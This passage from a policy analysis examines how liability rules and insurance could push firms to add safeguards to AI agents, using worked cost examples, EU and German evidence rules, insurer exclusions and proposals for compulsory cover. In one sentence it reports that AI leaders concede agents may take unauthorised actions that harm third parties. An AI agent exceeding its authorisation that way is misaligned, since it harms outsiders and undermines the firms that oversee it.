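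The EU's presumption, however, applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a firm that never recorded its agents' messages has none to disclose. German courts can make a defendant compile a new document, but only from information it already has. A firm that expects its logs to be embarrassing could therefore try to avoid creating them, although a judge might hold their absence against it in other ways. Firms could also delete logs before a victim sues. Victims generally have up to ten years after a product's release to start a claim, while the AI Act requires firms to keep logs of high-risk systems for only six months.

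Firms can also keep records but make them harder to obtain. Reed Smith advises clients to review how long they keep documents and to protect confidential legal analysis. If a firm has outside lawyers investigate a failure, a court may be unable to order the firm to hand over their report, which could be the clearest account of what the agents did. Trout notes that some liability insurers have encouraged policyholders to hide information.

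### Raising the chance that the firm pays

Lawmakers could make several of the victim's steps easier. The table adds one change at a time to the earlier example, in which approval would have to save the manufacturer $300,000 in damages to be worth its cost.

| Rule (invented figures, each row includes the changes above it) | Learn of the cause | Sue | Identify the firm | Prove carelessness | *q* | Damages that approval saves |
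|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0.08 | $50,000 |
| Presumption against firms without records | 60% | 40% | 90% | 70% | 0.15 | $91,000 |
| Strict liability | 60% | 40% | 90% | Not needed | 0.22 | $130,000 |
| Better odds lead more victims to sue | 60% | 70% | 90% | Not needed | 0.38 | $227,000 |
| Firms must tell victims what happened | 90% | 70% | 90% | Not needed | 0.57 | $340,000 |

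Only the full set is enough to make the manufacturer require approval. It is no longer enough if a quarter of the losses fall on people who can't sue, such as the suppliers' employees, because *q* then drops to 0.43.

The gap in the EU rules would close if courts presumed that a missing log would have supported the victim, even when the firm never made one. The firm could try to prove otherwise. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a related proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. One of their five factors is whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what the agent did.

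Businesses object that such rules expose their trade secrets. At the German hearing, Julian Kulaga of the Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that the bill's disclosure rules lacked safeguards for them, and that this could make products more expensive and weaken Germany as a place to do business. Parliament later added a procedure in which an independent expert examines sensitive evidence first. A presumption could also be harsh on small firms. If the bakery lost its logs when a computer failed, a dishonest supplier could invent a claim the bakery couldn't disprove. Lawmakers could limit the presumption to large payments and changes of bank details, set a fixed storage period, and still require the victim to show the claim is plausible.

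Mukherjee and Chang would leave the liability rules as they are and change how courts use evidence. A court would map how the companies, users and agents affected one another, and treat the system's safety features as evidence of how much care each company took. This could help it divide blame among the manufacturer and its vendors. But a court can't map these effects without good records, and firms might install features that make them look careful in court but do little in practice.

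Strict liability could be limited to specified acts, such as paying into an account that no person has verified or entering another company's computers without permission. The European Parliament went further in 2020 and called for strict liability for all operators of high-risk AI. The main objection is that a firm would pay even for harm it could not have prevented. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies have said even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that hurt third parties. This is also an argument for strict liability, because under negligence the injured third party would bear the cost of such accidents instead of the firm that chose to run the agent. However, strict liability could also discourage firms from using agents that do more good than harm, since a firm would pay for all the harm but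 receive only part of the benefit.

A list of acts that trigger liability would probably omit rejecting an invoice. Lawmakers are more likely to think of thefts and break-ins, and because rejecting an invoice is often correct, a court would still have to decide whether the invoice was valid.

None of these changes would help if the firm could not pay. German consumer groups have suggested a privately financed compensation fund if cases show a need for one. Parliament has since asked the government to examine the idea. A fund would pay the victims of a bankrupt firm, but it would give firms no reason to be careful unless riskier firms had to contribute more.

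## Can insurers require safeguards that the law does not?

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm's AI agents until the firm limits their access or has an outside party test them, even if no law requires either. But the insurer gains only from safeguards that reduce the claims it pays. It might therefore push a manufacturer to guard against its own financial losses, or against harm to suppliers who could sue it and win. It has no financial reason to care whether an order-matching agent treats a machine shop fairly if unfair treatment would not lead to a claim.

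### How insurance changes what a firm does

Insurance can make a firm less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example, scoped credentials cost the manufacturer $60,000 a year and remove a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million theft, an expected saving of $100,000 a year. If an insurer would repay the whole theft and charge the same premium with or without the credentials, the manufacturer would save nothing by using them and would drop them.

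An insurer has several ways to counter it:

- A deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the firm. If the deductible is $500,000, credentials save the manufacturer only $25,000 a year, which is still less than they cost. It would have to be at least $1.2 million for the manufacturer to keep them.
- A premium discount shares the insurer's saving. With the $500,000 deductible, credentials save the insurer $75,000 a year, and the manufacturer needs at least $35,000 to install them. Any discount between those amounts leaves both better off.
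- A condition of cover makes the credentials compulsory for any firm that wants the policy.
- Inspections let the insurer check before a loss. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still.
- Refusal to pay punishes a firm that broke the conditions. It can also hurt a supplier with a valid claim, if the firm can't pay the claim itself.

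Discounts and conditions work only if the insurer can tell what the firm has done. A questionnaire may not be enough. In EMA's survey, nearly all respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, although most gave the agents broad access.

### Policies that exclude AI

Insurers wrote many business policies before generative AI spread, so the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how insurers are now moving away from this "silent" cover. In January 2026, three optional exclusions became available from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists what each one removes:

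| ISO form | Type of policy | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI as any trained system that can create text or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, an association of insurance agents. That definition would include the language models that run agents.

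The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a firm could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. But *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, from the law firm Jones Day, notes that legal principles favour a narrow reading of exclusions and that policyholders can try to negotiate them away.

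Nobody knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. But AIG, one of those insurers, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. An insurer that excludes AI may lose clients to one that doesn't. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents.

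Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report, promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, so it benefits from the view that insurers need them. Two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, partly because insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies.

Insurers have good reason to be wary, because many of their clients use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year. If they all come from one shared model that fails once a century, the insurer pays $1 billion in the year it fails and nothing in the others. The average yearly payout is the same, but paying $1 billion at once could bankrupt the insurer.

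The ISO exclusions would hardly affect the purchasing system. The general liability policy covers injury, damaged property and defamation, so it wouldn't have covered a stolen payment or an unpaid invoice anyway. A firm usually needs a separate crime policy to cover lost money, and most firms lack one, according to CSIS.

### When the firm keeps the risk

An insurance exclusion can make a solvent firm more careful. If no insurer will cover the $2 million theft, scoped credentials again save the manufacturer the full $100,000 a year, so it has a reason to install them.

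The exclusion works only if the manufacturer knows about it. Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow their cover by revising forms and definitions, and that a firm may notice only when it makes a claim. A manufacturer that wrongly believes it is insured will be as careless as if it were.

An exclusion also doesn't help much if the firm couldn't pay for the harm. A payment company with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so excluding a possible $20 million theft from its coverage doesn't make it take the risk more seriously. The exclusion only removes the insurance money that might have compensated the victims.

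Large firms can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Fenwick suggests captives as a way to fill gaps in AI cover, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them. A captive can set money aside for losses but is a weak check on its parent. Trout expects captives to do little or nothing about overconfidence or the race for market share.

Exclusions might also discourage logging. If a firm's records don't show whether an agent or a clerk made a mistake, its insurer may find it harder to prove that an AI exclusion applies. This would matter less under Berkley's wording, where an allegation may be enough for the exclusion to apply.

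### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. Their clients seem willing to pay, which gives the insurers some bargaining power. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly cover generative AI.

The clearest example of an insurer requiring a safeguard is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup that offers up to $50 million of cover per client. It insures only firms certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outsiders test the agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

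Regular outside testing goes beyond what most vendors are known to do. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agent products they examined. But a vendor may want the certificate because it reassures customers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, attributes the boom in insurance startups to a lack of trust between new AI vendors and wary business customers. AIUC may therefore have turned outside testing into a safeguard that pays for itself for some vendors, instead of making them accept one that loses them money.

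Other insurers ask for less:

| Insurer | What it covers | What it asks of the client |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than agreed | An agreed measure of accuracy or errors |
| Beazley | Business risks that may involve AI | Answers to questions about AI governance |
| Testudo | Claims by others over the output of generative AI | No "invasive, time-consuming audits" |

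Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers AI errors, underperformance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per client. AXA XL adds AI cover to its cyber policies, but only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models. A manufacturer that buys its agents from a vendor would probably not qualify.

Testudo's policy would suit the manufacturer better. As Big I describes it, the policy covers financial losses that a firm's negligent use of AI causes to others. If a supplier proved that the manufacturer's negligent use of an agent had sent the supplier's money to a thief, Testudo could pay. But if Testudo doesn't check how the manufacturer approves payments, the policy might give the manufacturer less reason to have a person approve them.

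Munich Re's approach could in principle help suppliers. If the agreed measure counted wrongly rejected invoices as errors, Munich Re would have a reason to look for them. But the manufacturer would have to want that measure, and wrong rejections cost it very little.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that these insurers did little to make their clients safer. They expect the same of insurers that cover AI agents.

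Cyber insurers couldn't tell how common or costly attacks were, because most firms had no duty to report any except breaches of personal data. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge individual clients. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a firm had set up its protections. More thorough inspections risked driving clients to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, and a firm that spent more on security often got no discount.

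The strongest counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Many cyber insurers require it, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers often lack good evidence on which protections work best. Even insurers' claims records may omit which protections a client had, because the lawyers overseeing an investigation don't want that information to come up in court.

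Both accounts can be true, since insurers may have spread a useful protection without knowing how many losses it prevented. But multi-factor authentication mainly protects the firm that installs it. Its spread therefore suggests that insurers can get firms to adopt sooner a safeguard that is in their own interest but that they have neglected, which would help with least privilege. It is much weaker evidence that insurers can make firms slow their agents down to protect strangers.

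Trout argues that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on a few required protections. AI systems are also fairly cheap to test with simulated attacks, so an insurer could send the manufacturer's agents forged invoices and see how many they pay. An insurer would find it harder to check whether a clerk reads the payments she approves.

According to Trout, even crude premiums can give firms a reason to use less AI, because those that use more pay more. But a premium based only on the number of payments doesn't reward the manufacturer for making each payment safer. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose basing premiums on measurements taken inside the model, such as how persistently it pursues a goal. The method still needs testing, and it wouldn't by itself show whether the agent can access a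 bank account.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require firms to report incidents than rely on liability and insurance. Such reports would also help insurers. Trout wants insurers to share standardised incident data.

### Harm that leads to no claim

Suppose an insurer covers the manufacturer's liability to its suppliers. Human approval of supplier changes and large payments would prevent $600,000 a year in losses to outsiders. In the earlier estimate, so few victims sue and win that the manufacturer pays for only about 8% of those losses. Approval would save the insurer about $50,000 a year, so it wouldn't offer a larger discount than that. The manufacturer would lose $300,000 a year by adding approval, or $250,000 with the full discount.

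The insurer could make approval a condition of cover, but the manufacturer would then have to spend $400,000 a year to get the policy. It would probably buy from another insurer or go without. If the insurer also covered the manufacturer's own stolen and duplicate payments, the $100,000 that approval saves on those would go to the insurer, but the insurer and manufacturer together would still save only $150,000.

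The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, makes the general point that insurance probably won't work without liability. Trout agrees that insurers can influence how firms treat other people only to the extent that the firms are liable.

An insurer may even find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout cites research that found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how not to get sued. The manufacturer's insurer might similarly advise the manufacturer to reserve the right, in every contract, to reject any invoice with a discrepancy. That would reduce claims but leave the machine shop less protected.

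An insurer's interest in requiring safeguards also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a firm with others in its industry, so an insurer that covers most of an industry may prefer standards to stay low. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whatever other firms do, so it gains more from prevention.

Workers' compensation shows what insurers can do once the law makes someone pay. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then had a reason to look for dangerous machines, because each injury led to a claim, and they began sending inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in industry probably contributed.

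The machine shop could insure itself against customers who don't pay, but insurers usually don't pay out on an invoice while the customer is disputing it, and the manufacturer's agents have disputed this one three times.

### When compulsory insurance could help

Trout uses a two-step test for whether insurance will reduce harm despite moral hazard. The first step is to ask whether firms already take too little care, for example because they can't pay for the harm, underestimate rare disasters or are racing competitors. If they already take the right amount, an insurer has nothing to improve.

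Insurers try hardest to reduce their clients' risks when they cover a few large clients for very large losses, because one careful inspection can then save them a lot of money. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to the firms they insure, have the best record. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have increased it, while insurance against rare, severe pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced it.

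Compulsory insurance can correct for a firm's limited assets. In the earlier example, liability alone was not enough to make a payment company with $5 million adopt human approval. Approval costs the company $300,000 a year more than it saves, and without it the company could expect to pay at most $150,000 a year in damages for a possible $20 million theft. If the law required $20 million of cover and victims always recovered their losses, the premium would include the full expected loss of $600,000 a year. Approval could remove that part of the premium, so the company would adopt it. This works as long as victims recover at least half of their losses and the insurer can check that approval happens.

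Trout nevertheless opposes requiring insurance from every firm that uses AI, and compares two designs:

| | Broad scheme, which Trout opposes | Narrow scheme, which Trout supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
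| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the specified risks |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no captives owned by one developer |

Under the broad scheme, he expects insurers to compete for clients, do little checking beforehand and wait to see what claims come in. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on a single developer would have too much to lose by waiting, so it would study the risk and demand safeguards first.

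Nobody sells that much cover today. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Trout estimates that insurers would charge 6–10% of the coverage limit for a policy of that size, or $18–30 million a year. He thinks the market would probably fail to supply cover much above $500 million, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't form one, he would have the government force insurers to create a joint pool.

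His model is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a mutual insurer and an institute that inspects plants. The mutual now insures only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections when setting premiums. However, another insurer already covered the industry's liability to outsiders at the time of the accident. Federal regulators can also revoke a plant's licence, so insurers don't deserve all the credit for later improvements.

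Whether insurers could price the risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain. Trout points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data but estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. But developers replace AI models far faster than utilities replace reactors, so an insurer's estimate could soon be out of date. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to be wary of large policies when many losses could happen at once.

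Trout now works at AIUC, which would benefit if insurers had a greater role. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argue more broadly that insurers can reward safer AI as fire insurers once rewarded safer buildings.

The narrow scheme would exclude the payment company as well as the manufacturer, because a $20 million theft is far too small to qualify. Lawmakers could instead require insurance based on how much money a firm's agents can move, which would include the payment company and exempt the bakery. Insurers make less effort with small policies, so the requirement would work best for safeguards that software can check cheaply, such as a bank's rule that two separate logins must approve each new account.
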